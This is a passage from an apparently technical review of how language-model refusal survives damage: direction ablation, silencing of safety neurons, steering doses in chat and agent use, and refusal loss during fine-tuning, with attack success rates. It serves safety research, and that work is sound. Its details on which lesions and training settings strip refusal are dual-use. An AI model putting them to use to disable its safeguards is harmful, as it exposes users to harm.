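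The directions' contributions might instead add up. Suppose that five directions each contribute 2 to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the total is above 9. The undamaged total is 10, so losing any one direction lowers it to 8 and the model complies. A second model with the same five directions but a threshold of 7 could lose any one of them and still refuse, but not two. It has some redundancy only because its refusal margin of 3 is larger than any single contribution. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound works the same way, dividing spare accuracy by the largest weight.

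The data fit an additive model, in which each direction contributes to refusal, better than a strict chain, in which removing any one direction would disable it. In Gemma-2-2B, the attack success rate (ASR) kept rising as Wollschläger and colleagues removed more of the independent directions together. With four removed, the ASR was higher than with the 2024 direction alone removed, and further removals raised it little.

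The directions may also feed into the same later step, so that any one of them can trigger a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers some support for this. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many simpler features, and found a small core of features that recurred across the refusal categories. Each category also had its own features, which seemed to affect how a model words its refusal more than whether it refuses.

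"Fail-open" describes the worst case here. Coalson and Hong chose the direction with the greatest effect out of thousands and removed it throughout the network, so later layers could not restore the signal along it. A fault in one randomly chosen component is much milder, and these results don't imply that it would disable refusal.

### When refusal survives a lesion

Even after the worst-case lesion, which removed its refusal direction, Gemma-2-9B gave no harmful answer to 40% or 56% of the requests, depending on the version of the direction. The judge counted only harmful answers, so some of the other replies may have been useless rather than refusals.

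Lesions specific to one category were often much less effective. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* removed each of its 11 directions one at a time and tested the models on the same set of requests they had originally refused. The table gives the share of those requests that the models no longer refused.

| Model | Flipped by removing one category's direction | Flipped by removing a mixed direction |
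|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% to 14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% to 39% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 1% to 74% | 87% |

The mixed direction came from requests sampled across all 11 categories. Its large effect suggests that the categories share a component whose removal disables most refusals, and that the direction for any one category captures this component poorly.

However, the paper's description of its results is hard to reconcile with these numbers. It reports that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of refusals for other reasons remained. But the table of flips shows only 2% to 14% for the main safety direction, even though safety requests make up a large part of the categories. The study estimated each direction from only 32 refused and 32 answered requests, so a small effect could also reflect a poor estimate.

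In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) ranked attention heads by what the heads attend to rather than by their effect on refusal. When they removed the highest-ranked heads, refusal largely survived.

Ranking components by anything other than the effect of removing them can be misleading. For more than half of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 attention heads, Wei and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy from that head's activations alone. Yet removing the most informative heads reduced refusal less than removing selected weights did, for the same loss of general ability. Many of the components that carry information about harm are not necessary for refusal.

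### Searching for backup neurons

A single search will miss any backups that act only when the main pathway fails. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, therefore searched ten vision-language models in rounds. They looked for neurons that support refusal, silenced them, and searched the damaged model again, up to three times. The models accept images as well as text and have 2 to 32 billion weights. A neuron in this study is a single activation value, not a weight.

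A neuron counted only if it affected refusal significantly more than 300 control neurons did. The table's last column shows refusal of directly harmful text requests after the researchers silenced the neurons from all rounds. Each value is an average over eight image conditions, one of which had no image.

| Model | Neurons found in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
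| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76, 22, 7 | 84.8% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34, 10, 4 | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55, 26, 11 | 98.3% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50, 10, 13 | 97.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67, 30, 3 | 98.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50, 55, 25 | 97.9% | 57.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60, 11, 11 | 88.3% | 45.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43, 21, 13 | 89.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64, 29, 30 | 98.4% | 71.7% |
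| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40, 1, 10 | 72.5% | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues found only 38% to 78% of the neurons in the first round, and they regard those found in later rounds as backups that the dominant neurons had masked. The total was 48 to 130 neurons per model, or about 0.01% of all neurons. General ability hardly changed. Perplexity rose by at most 7.4%, and accuracy on the MMLU exam moved by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested on it.

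The later neurons may not all be backups. Each round could test only a fixed number of candidates and compared them with a fresh set of controls, so a neuron that narrowly missed the first round could pass the second without any change in its role. The refusal rates in the table combine all the rounds, so they don't show whether the later neurons kept refusal going after the first group was silenced, as backups would.

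The number of neurons silenced is a poor predictor of how much refusal a model loses. Silencing 48 neurons lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate by 87 points, while silencing 100 lowered Qwen3.5-9B's by only 8. The model's original refusal rate predicts the loss better. The five models that originally refused at least 97% of the requests lost 23 points on average, and the other five lost 63. The first group probably lost less because its refusal margins were larger, as with compression.

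The measured loss also depends on the choice of requests. Gemma-4-31B lost 27 points in the table but only 2 on a separate set of harmful questions. In some models, the lesion mostly removed stock refusal phrases. In the most extreme case, the drop in refusals counted by a judge model was only 9% of the drop counted by phrase matching, so the model was still refusing but in different words.

For refusals triggered by a harmful image with a neutral text request, the same search found at most nine neurons per model, and silencing them had no consistent effect on new images. Li and colleagues then removed directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Refusal of harmful images fell by 33 points when they removed five directions and by 53 when they removed fifty. Refusal of harmful text fell by only 5 or 6 points. They infer that text refusal is concentrated in about five directions, while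 image refusal needs at least fifty.

The text figures are weak support for that inference, because removing random directions already reduced refusal by 1 to 3 points. The lesion's small effect may mean that it missed most of what supports text refusal. The image figures do show that a spread-out mechanism is not necessarily robust. Removing fifty random directions reduced image refusal by 25 points but text refusal by only 3. The two tests used different layers, so the comparison is not exact. If refusal depends on many directions at once, a deliberate lesion has no small set of them to target, but almost any damage will affect some of them.

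### Whether models repair themselves

This search is based on self-repair, in which other components offset part of the effect of removing one. McGrath and colleagues described it in 2023 in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. When they disabled one layer during a test of factual recall, other layers made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

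In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was partial and noisy, and concluded that it was unlikely to have a single mechanism. They traced some of it to the rescaling that models apply to their activations. For example, rescaling activations of 3 and 4 to a combined size of 1 divides each by 5 (the square root of 9 + 16), so the 4 becomes 0.8. If the 3 is removed, the 4 becomes 1, even though no component has reacted to the damage. They traced another part to neurons in late layers that normally counteract an earlier component's output and do so less when that component is removed.

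Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that this second process accounts for most of what looks like repair. They asked four chat models, with seven to nine billion weights, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one fact. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons, which they call the core. Replacing the core's values with those it had for the partner statement reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

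They then changed the core's signal in steps instead of simply deleting it. Their dose, λ, is 1 in the undamaged model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes a statement from its partner, and −1 when its signal is fully reversed. Damage therefore increases as λ falls. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, and found approximately

E(λ) = own + gain × λ

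where "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and "gain" is how strongly the component responds to the core's signal.

Suppose a component has an own contribution of 0.2 and a gain of −0.6. In the undamaged model it contributes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so it works against the right answer. When the core's signal is gone, it contributes 0.2. The component follows the same rule in both states, and its contribution rises by 0.6 only because the damage removes the negative term. A researcher who compares only these two states may mistakenly conclude that a backup has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

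The researchers examined 81 later components, of which 68 had a reliable slope. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which have a positive gain and so lose part of their contribution along with the core. Of the other 13 components, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose weights were visibly linked to words for truth or falsehood.

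Testing intermediate doses can distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Such a backup would contribute nothing new until the damage passed some level, then contribute more. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was about 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch between doses of 1 and −1, though another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. The response leveled off beyond full reversal.

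Other checks support the idea that the opposition exists before any damage. Components whose weights lined up more closely with the core's output tended to show larger gains, and Ahmad and colleagues could calculate this alignment without running the model. The base models showed the same response before instruction training. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the apparent repair they examined. They also tested GPT-2 Small, an old model, on identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Seven of the ten attention heads they could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

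### What this means for damage to refusal

The dose scale shows a general problem with lesion experiments. Setting a neuron to zero is meant to remove a signal, but it can exaggerate the opposite signal instead. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a harmful request and 1 on a matching harmless one. The neutral point is 2, and an activation of 1 already signals a harmless request, so setting the neuron to zero overshoots to a dose of −2.

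Li and colleagues held each silenced neuron at its average value for harmless requests rather than at zero. This is a dose of about −1 on this scale. Their lesions therefore removed evidence of harm and also made the affected neurons indicate a harmless request. A model that fails this test might still behave safely if the neurons simply stopped carrying information.

Counterweights would also affect a damage curve differently from backups. Suppose losing a component reduces the refusal margin in proportion to the dose, and counterweights restore 40% of the loss at every dose. The margin then shrinks at 60% of the rate it would without them, so the same loss takes 1.67 times the dose. In the damage-curve formula, the midpoint d50 rises by two thirds and the steepness h stays the same. A true backup would instead maintain refusal over a range of doses and could make the eventual collapse steeper.

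It is uncertain whether refusal has such counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested factual verdicts given in one word, and they note that their results may not extend to tasks that require longer text. The difference is smaller than it seems because a refusal depends heavily on its first few words, but a model can still switch between refusing and complying later in a reply. The counterweights were also already present in the base models, which learn facts during their long initial training. Safety training is much shorter and may not create similar counterweights for refusal.

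Some evidence suggests that refusal has real backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that Prakash and colleagues (2026) found "hydra" features that stay dormant until earlier refusal features are suppressed. These dormant features may turn on only past some threshold, rather than responding in proportion from the start, but comparing only the intact and fully suppressed states cannot show which happens. Researchers would have to weaken the earlier features in steps and measure how the later ones respond at each step.

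## Graded steering of activations

Steering lets researchers weaken or strengthen a refusal signal in small steps instead of removing it outright. While the model runs, they add a multiple of a fixed direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one word, v is the direction and α is the dose. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) scales v to a length of 1, so the size of the dose is the distance the activations move. If v points towards refusal, a positive dose makes the model refuse more and a negative dose makes it refuse less.

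Steering has a cleaner dose scale than any other kind of damage. The dose, or steering strength, can take any value, whereas quantization uses whole numbers of bits, and each further tenth of the weights pruned changes a model by a different amount. Steering also does not change the weights, so researchers can test one request at many doses. Bodin and colleagues did this at every whole-number dose in a range, and did not count garbled text as a changed answer. The lowest dose that changes whether the model refuses a request is a fairly direct measure of that request's refusal margin, in units of the chosen steering direction.

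In Tülu-3-8B, an open-weight model, Bodin and colleagues found that between 73% and 99% of requests flipped at some dose, depending on which examples they used to compute the steering direction. These figures average steering towards refusal and away from it. So a request that never flips may have a large margin, or the direction may be poor.

### Comparing doses between models

A dose of 10 is large for activations with an overall size of 20 but small for activations with a size of 200. Because this size varies a lot between layers and model families, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses the dose as a fraction of the activations' size. *Angular Steering* (2025) instead rotates the activations and uses the angle as the dose.

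If v is perpendicular to h, a relative dose of 0.1 turns the activations by about 6°, a dose of 1 by 45° and a dose of 10 by 84°. Models rescale their activations before later layers use them, so the angle matters more than the length. Increasing an already large dose therefore has less and less effect, and the angle never reaches 90°.

### Steering along eleven refusal directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steered Gemma-2-9B towards refusal along each of 11 directions. This tests the boundary between refusal and compliance by adding refusals instead of removing them. Even at the lowest strength in the paper's table, the model refused 89% to 97% of harmful requests, which left little room for a further rise. The directions differed mainly in how many harmless requests they made the model refuse.

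| Steering strength | Harmless requests refused, seven safety and content-policy directions | Harmless requests refused, four directions for model limits and unclear requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% to 29% | 20% to 24% |
| 30 | 56% to 82% | 38% to 40% |
| 60 | 96% to 100% | 47% to 71% |
| 100 | 98% to 100% | 88% to 97% |

The safety and content-policy directions were close to their maximum effect at a strength of 60, while the other four still had room to rise. (The unsteered model supposedly refused 50% of the harmless requests. Mild steering towards refusal should not halve that figure, so the first row may not be comparable with the unsteered model.)

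Both groups may be following the same curve at different effective doses. The four slower directions have cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.57 with the direction for requests about crime. If only the part they share with the crime direction causes refusal, a dose along any of them should have about the same effect as half that dose along the crime direction. Consistent with this, their results at a dose of 60 resemble the safety directions' results at 30. The four also rank in the same order by similarity to the crime direction as by effect at 60.

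Halving the effective dose doubles the midpoint but leaves the steepness h unchanged. The more gradual rise may therefore come from a less efficient direction rather than a less sharp threshold. Four directions are too few to establish this, and the study did not test it.

### Midpoints in chat and in agents

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Lucas Pinto tested whether a steering dose measured in chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent. The study covers eight combinations of model and steering direction across six open-weight models, with up to 200 requests each. In the agent setting, the model received the same task inside a template that told it to reason in steps and use tools, which were dummies.

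Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting and compared the midpoints, the doses at which steering had half its full effect. Two of the eight combinations failed a validity check. The table gives the other six, with 95% intervals for the differences.

| Model and effect of steering | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Difference | Agent midpoint as share of chat midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
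| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.841 | 5.854 | +1.013 (0.777 to 1.273) | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.049 | 6.194 | −10.855 (−15.814 to −4.614) | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.008 | 20.640 | −12.368 (−13.726 to −10.876) | 63% |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.875 | 12.378 | −5.497 (−7.851 to −3.175) | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 62% |
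| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.763 | 17.526 | −0.237 (−1.303 to 0.818) | 99% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost its refusals as an agent at little more than a third of the dose needed in chat, so measuring its safety margin in chat would have greatly overstated its margin as an agent. The raw differences are not comparable between models because their activations differ so much in size, so the last column is better for comparing them.

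The evidence that midpoints can also rise is weaker because it comes only from Llama-3.1-8B. When Pinto left out the doses above the validity limit, the interval for Llama's shift became −0.034 to 1.587, which includes zero. Besides the agent template, the settings also differed in that only the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging compliance.

Activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting, so the same dose was relatively larger there. This would lower every midpoint by about 9% to 14%, which cannot explain the 64% fall in Qwen2.5-7B or the rise in Llama.

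Pinto also reports a failed prediction. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto publicly predicted that its midpoint would be higher in agent use, with the largest shift of any model after adjusting for scale. The midpoint was 38% lower. The forecasting method had ranked all the earlier models correctly, but there were only four or five of them. Pinto designed an experiment to find the cause of the shifts by editing the agent template, but never ran it.

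### Why a single dose is not enough

Suppose that a steering dose of 10 removes 50% of a model's refusals in chat and 20% in agent use. The agent's curve may have shifted to higher doses, or steering may have a weaker maximum effect on the agent. If the curve has a steepness of 4, the result fits either a midpoint of 14.1 instead of 10 or an unchanged midpoint with a maximum loss of 40%. A second measurement, at a dose of 20, is needed to distinguish these explanations. At that dose, the agent would lose 80% of its refusals if the curve had shifted and 38% if the maximum effect were weaker.

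The same problem appears in Pinto's data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of steering in agent use was between 7% and 111% of its effect in chat, depending on the dose. For steering that reduced refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the range was 87% to 261%. Researchers who tested only one dose could have found either model more sensitive to steering as an agent than in chat, or less sensitive, depending on the dose they chose. Comparing two compressed models at a single bit-width has the same weakness.

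Across the full curves, shifting the chat curve sideways matched the agent curve better than changing its height in all five cases Pinto tested, or in four of the five without the highest doses. In three cases, though, the shift near the top of the curve differed from the shift near the bottom.

Widely spaced doses can also hide the shape of a collapse. In older data that Pinto rechecked, Llama-3.1-8B refused 72% of requests at a dose of 4 and none at 8, in both chat and agent use. If its refusal rate started at 100% and fell to 1% by a dose of 8, the steepness would be about 8. The fall is clearly sharp, but Pinto could not fit a midpoint because the data had no dose between 4 and 8.

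### When broken output looks like a threshold

A model that stops writing coherent text also stops refusing in any meaningful sense. Steering that raised refusal in OLMo-2-7B had almost its maximum measured effect in agent use at a dose of 30, but no measured effect at 43. The share of coherent replies fell from 23% at a dose of 30 to 1% (2 of 200) at 43.

Because the curve fit included this collapse as a response to steering, it put the midpoint at 37.1, which made the agent seem much harder to steer than the chat model. The measured responses first passed 50% at doses that implied a small shift in the opposite direction. Pinto therefore excluded the result, although it was the largest upward shift in the study. The check compared steering with random directions of the same length and rejected any midpoint at or beyond the dose where the real direction separated the two settings no better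 than the random ones did. Starling-7B failed the same check.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) explains why this ceiling exists. As the dose grows, the added direction outweighs everything else in the activations, and the prompt has almost no effect on the output. The ceiling also depends on how well researchers have estimated the direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that directions computed from 100 or more examples still worked at stronger doses than those computed from ten, because they contained less noise.

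Very strong steering can bring refusal back for the same reason. If every request leads to nearly the same output, the model will refuse almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) isolated the part of a steering direction to which the model is most sensitive. Steering along that part with either sign disrupted coherent control. Llama refused 100% of the requests when steered with the sign that should have reduced refusal.

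Refusal can also fall again under steering meant to increase it. When *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steered Llama with features for incomplete requests, refusal of harmful requests fell from 97% to 92% and then 77% as the strength rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The model still refused at least 95% of harmless requests. It had probably stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so neither kind of rebound is a recovery of the original safeguard. These experiments also don't show refusal disappearing and then returning as the strength increases along a single direction, which would be the clearest evidence of a rebound.

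### Random directions and random noise

Steering might reduce refusal because of the direction it pushes the activations, or just because it disturbs them. Steering in random directions helps separate these effects. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction overlaps with the refusal direction by only 1/√4096, or about 1.6%. A typical random push would have to be 64 times as long to move the activations equally far along the refusal direction, and half of all random pushes would move them towards refusal.

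Random pushes can still make models comply with a minority of harmful requests, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Since these pushes overlap so little with the refusal direction, much of their effect probably comes from general disturbance. Consistent with this, the strongest activation noise that Liu and colleagues added to Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered general accuracy as well as refusal.

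General disturbance also produces less orderly curves. When *Angular Steering* rotated activations in a plane defined by the refusal direction and one random direction, control became weaker and less smooth in most models. With two random directions, the refusal curve of Qwen2.5-3B was spiky and erratic. Pinto tested at least five random directions per combination. Subtracting their average effect increased the downward shift in OLMo-2-7B from 5.5 to 8.3, so the general disturbance was not negligible.

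The simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests why steering along a well-chosen direction can change refusal while leaving a language model fluent. When steering is weak, the targeted behavior changes in proportion to the steering strength, but the average prediction of text worsens in proportion to the square of that strength. Reducing an already small strength to a tenth therefore reduces the change in behavior to about a tenth and the loss in prediction quality to about a hundredth.

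### Internal thresholds and ordinary damage

Some evidence of thresholds does not depend on scoring replies as refusals or answers. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved activations gradually from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed within certain regions of activation space but changed quickly at their boundaries. The boundaries sharpened with training and with model size, and untrained models had none. Moving between two prompts typically crossed one boundary while hundreds or thousands of internal units switched on or off, so the threshold does not correspond to a single neuron switching. These experiments did not test refusal specifically.

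*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures such a threshold as the smallest rotation that changes later activations by more than a set amount. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues) tracks the probability the model assigns to its original reply as its activations change. Applied to refusal, either measure could show a model getting closer to complying while it still refuses.

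Ordinary damage rarely moves activations as far in one direction as steering does. If rounding moves a layer's activations by 10% of their size in a random direction, the movement along the refusal direction is only about 0.16% of their size. Steering at a relative dose of 0.1 moves them the full 10% along that direction. If 32 layers add independent rounding errors, the total along the refusal direction grows to about 0.9%. If every layer's error points the same way, it reaches 5%. This estimate ignores how later layers amplify or correct errors, but it suggests that ordinary damage approaches steering doses only when its errors are systematic. A steering midpoint therefore cannot predict how many bits of precision a model can lose.

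The exception is steering that operators use to make a model more helpful or to control the format of its output. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors partly overlap with the refusal direction and consistently shift the attack success rate. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even vectors computed from harmless data can make a model less likely to begin its response with a refusal and shrink the safety margin.

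## Loss of refusal during further training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces error on the new examples. Successive steps often point in similar directions, so they add up. If every step has a length of 1, a hundred steps in the same direction move the weights a distance of 100, while a hundred random steps typically move them only 10 (the square root of 100). Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusal with a much smaller total change than random noise requires.

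Fine-tuning can also rebuild refusal, whereas noise and rounding do not systematically restore it. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench rose from nearly zero to 95%. When they added 100 examples of safe behavior to the same data, the ASR stayed near zero. The number of training steps does not fully measure the dose, because the effect also depends on the data and on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

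### How much harm harmless data does

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They started from each model as released and from versions given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They either trained all the weights or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The table gives ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

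| Model, extra safety examples | ASR before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
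| Qwen, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, 100 examples did about as much damage as 5,000. Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20 take only 25 steps, so most of the collapse happened within those steps, but the data don't show how gradual it was. It may have been very fast. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by He, Xia and Henderson in which refusal dropped sharply within five steps of training on ordinary instructions.

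Refusal declined far more gradually under LoRA. For the two Llama versions that started with an ASR of 0%, the damage-curve formula gives a steepness h of only 0.3 to 0.4 if the dose is the number of examples, though each estimate rests on two doses. Refusal can therefore collapse suddenly or decline slowly in the same model trained on the same data, depending on the training method.

A low attack success rate (ASR) before fine-tuning did not mean that refusal would last. Extra safety training on 256 examples lowered Llama's initial ASR from 6.2% to zero, but after fine-tuning, this version had a higher ASR than the released model in all four conditions.

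Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. After training on 100 examples, the released Qwen's score on the MMLU exam fell from 74% to 70%, while Llama's fell from 69% to 55%. Random guessing scores 25%, so Llama had lost nearly a third of its margin over guessing. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28%, barely above guessing. Few customers would deploy that model, so its high ASR matters less than Qwen's.

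These training settings were probably harsh. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, and its ASR rose only from 3.2% to 9.8%. Guo and colleagues raised it to 66.9% with 100 Dolly examples, using a learning rate 2.5 times as high and five passes through the data instead of three. The two groups also tested different harmful requests, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap.

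The choice between LoRA and full training also helps explain why *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the harmfulness of its replies stayed at 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. In Guo and colleagues' study, LoRA training on 100 examples did not raise the released model's ASR either.

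### Which examples do the damage

One common explanation is gradient conflict. A training example conflicts with safety if it would change the model's weights in a similar way to harmful data. If a few conflicting examples caused the damage, removing them should protect refusal.

Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict instead of 100 random ones. This lowered ASR from 83.0% to 54.2% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, from 76.2% to 52.7% in the released model, and from 63.4% to 54.6% in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples. A different method of ranking the examples was less reliable and raised ASR to 70.6% in the last of these versions. Conflict seems to affect how severe the damage is, but the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests even after training on the least conflicting examples.

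Bach and colleagues looked at the size of each example's gradient instead of its direction. They trained on the 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median size, or 3,000 chosen at random.

| Model | ASR before | Near-median gradients | Random | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

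The examples with the largest gradients were often tasks that require a short answer where the model would normally write a long one. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples make the model revert towards its behavior before safety training. They call this elasticity, after earlier work in which researchers argued that pretraining influences a model more strongly than later training because it uses far more text. The models trained on these examples did write more like their pretrained versions, but this does not establish the cause. Larger gradients also move the weights farther, but their size alone is unlikely to explain the damage, because capping it was not enough to prevent the damage.

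Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the change in behavior that training requires. A model that learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse may also refuse harmful ones less often. In their experiments, refusal of harmful requests dropped sharply only when training required a large shift from refusing to answering and the model could not make that shift by learning a narrow surface rule. When such a rule was available, refusal sometimes fell early in training and then largely recovered.

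ASR also depended on the share of such examples in the training data. It rose from 11% when they made up 10% of the data to 94% when they made up 100%, with most of the increase above 70%. A filter that looked only for harmful content flagged none of these examples, so checking a customer's data for harmful text is not enough, and an operator also needs to test the resulting model.

### Movement out of the safety basin

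Peng and colleagues explain the loss of refusal as movement out of the safety basin. They saved Llama-2-7B-Chat after each of five passes through the 100 harmful examples. Each pass moved the model farther from its original weights, and it ended up outside the basin. The model trained on the mixture of harmful and safe examples stayed inside.

Saying that the model left the basin partly restates the result, because the basin is defined as the region where the model refuses. Peng and colleagues also plotted the saved models along the line from the original weights to the final ones, where almost any fine-tuning would appear as steady progress. They saved only one model per pass through the training data, so they could not tell whether refusal fell suddenly.

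The explanation would be more useful if measuring a model's basin before fine-tuning could predict how well the model withstands it. The VISAGE score measures a basin's average depth, and Llama-2 scores higher than Vicuna. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2's ASR was slightly lower than Vicuna's, at 85% compared with 89%. This fits the prediction, but a four-point gap between two models is very little evidence.

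Bach and colleagues measured the basin again after harmless fine-tuning. Training Qwen2.5-7B on random Dolly examples lowered its VISAGE score by 21.5 points, from 78.5 to 57.0, while its ASR without noise rose by only 10.6 points. The same rise in ASR at every noise level would have lowered the score by only about 10.6 points, so the fine-tuned model had also become more sensitive to noise.

They describe this as a narrower basin, but fine-tuning cannot change the refusal rate at any given setting of the weights. It must have moved the model to a setting with fewer safe settings nearby. This suggests a risk for a model that a customer fine-tunes and then compresses, since fine-tuning may reduce its tolerance for compression.

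*AsFT* offers further evidence that loss of refusal depends on the direction in which a model's weights move as well as the distance. Llama-2-7B still refused when its weights moved a long way along the line between its versions with and without safety training, but it lost refusal much sooner when they moved in the direction of training on harmful data.

### Curvature and the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues try to explain why training on unrelated data changes the weights along the sensitive directions. Suppose refusal depends on 1,000 directions in a model with seven billion weights. A random update would have about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions, or about 0.04% of its length. Random updates of ordinary size should therefore be nearly harmless.

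Fine-tuning updates are not random. They follow the direction that reduces error on the new task fastest, and because the error surface is curved, that direction changes as the weights move. Training may therefore start perpendicular to every sensitive direction and later turn towards some of them.

Springer and colleagues state three conditions for this. Safety must depend sharply on a small set of directions, the first updates must nearly miss them, and the curvature must push later updates towards them. The speed of movement towards the sensitive directions then grows in proportion to training time t, like that of a ball rolling from rest down an even slope, and the distance covered grows with t². Safety is assumed to be at its best before fine-tuning, so the first small movement costs almost nothing, and the loss grows with the square of the distance. Putting these together gives

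safety loss ≈ ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

where γ is the strength of the push, scaled by how sensitive the directions are. Springer and colleagues present this growth as a lower bound, so the real loss could be larger.

Under this law, a loss of 0.01 at step 10 becomes 0.16 at step 20 and 0.81 at step 30. A request with a margin of 0.5 in the same units would lose about a third of that margin by step 20 and flip at about step 27. An observer who saw only the replies would see a sudden failure, even though the loss grew smoothly.

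When training data push towards the sensitive directions from the first step, the distance instead grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t². This damage starts earlier but accelerates less. The fourth-power law therefore fits best where a first check of the updates would show no problem.

The law describes the average log-probability of safe replies, so how much the refusal rate changes still depends on the margins. It also assumes smooth training in very small steps and applies only to the early part of training. The law is stated for a model whose safety starts at its best, but Springer and colleagues show that a weaker local condition is enough.

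A more serious problem is that the proof neglects an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The neglected term could therefore cancel the entire predicted loss in the early period that the law describes, so the fourth-power law is a plausible approximation rather than an established theorem.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They found that the models' sensitivity was indeed concentrated in a few directions. They then computed an overlap score, which measures how much of the weight change lies in those directions. With full fine-tuning, the more damaging datasets mostly had higher scores, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship between score and damage. The experiments do not test the exponent, because they measured neither γ nor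 the loss at successive steps.

Guo and colleagues' LoRA results suggest that any fourth-power growth must end early. Training on 5,000 examples took about 40 times as many steps as training on 100, so fourth-power growth throughout would have multiplied the loss by more than two million. But the ASR of the Llama version with the most safety training rose only from 11% to 31%.

### Evidence for a real transition

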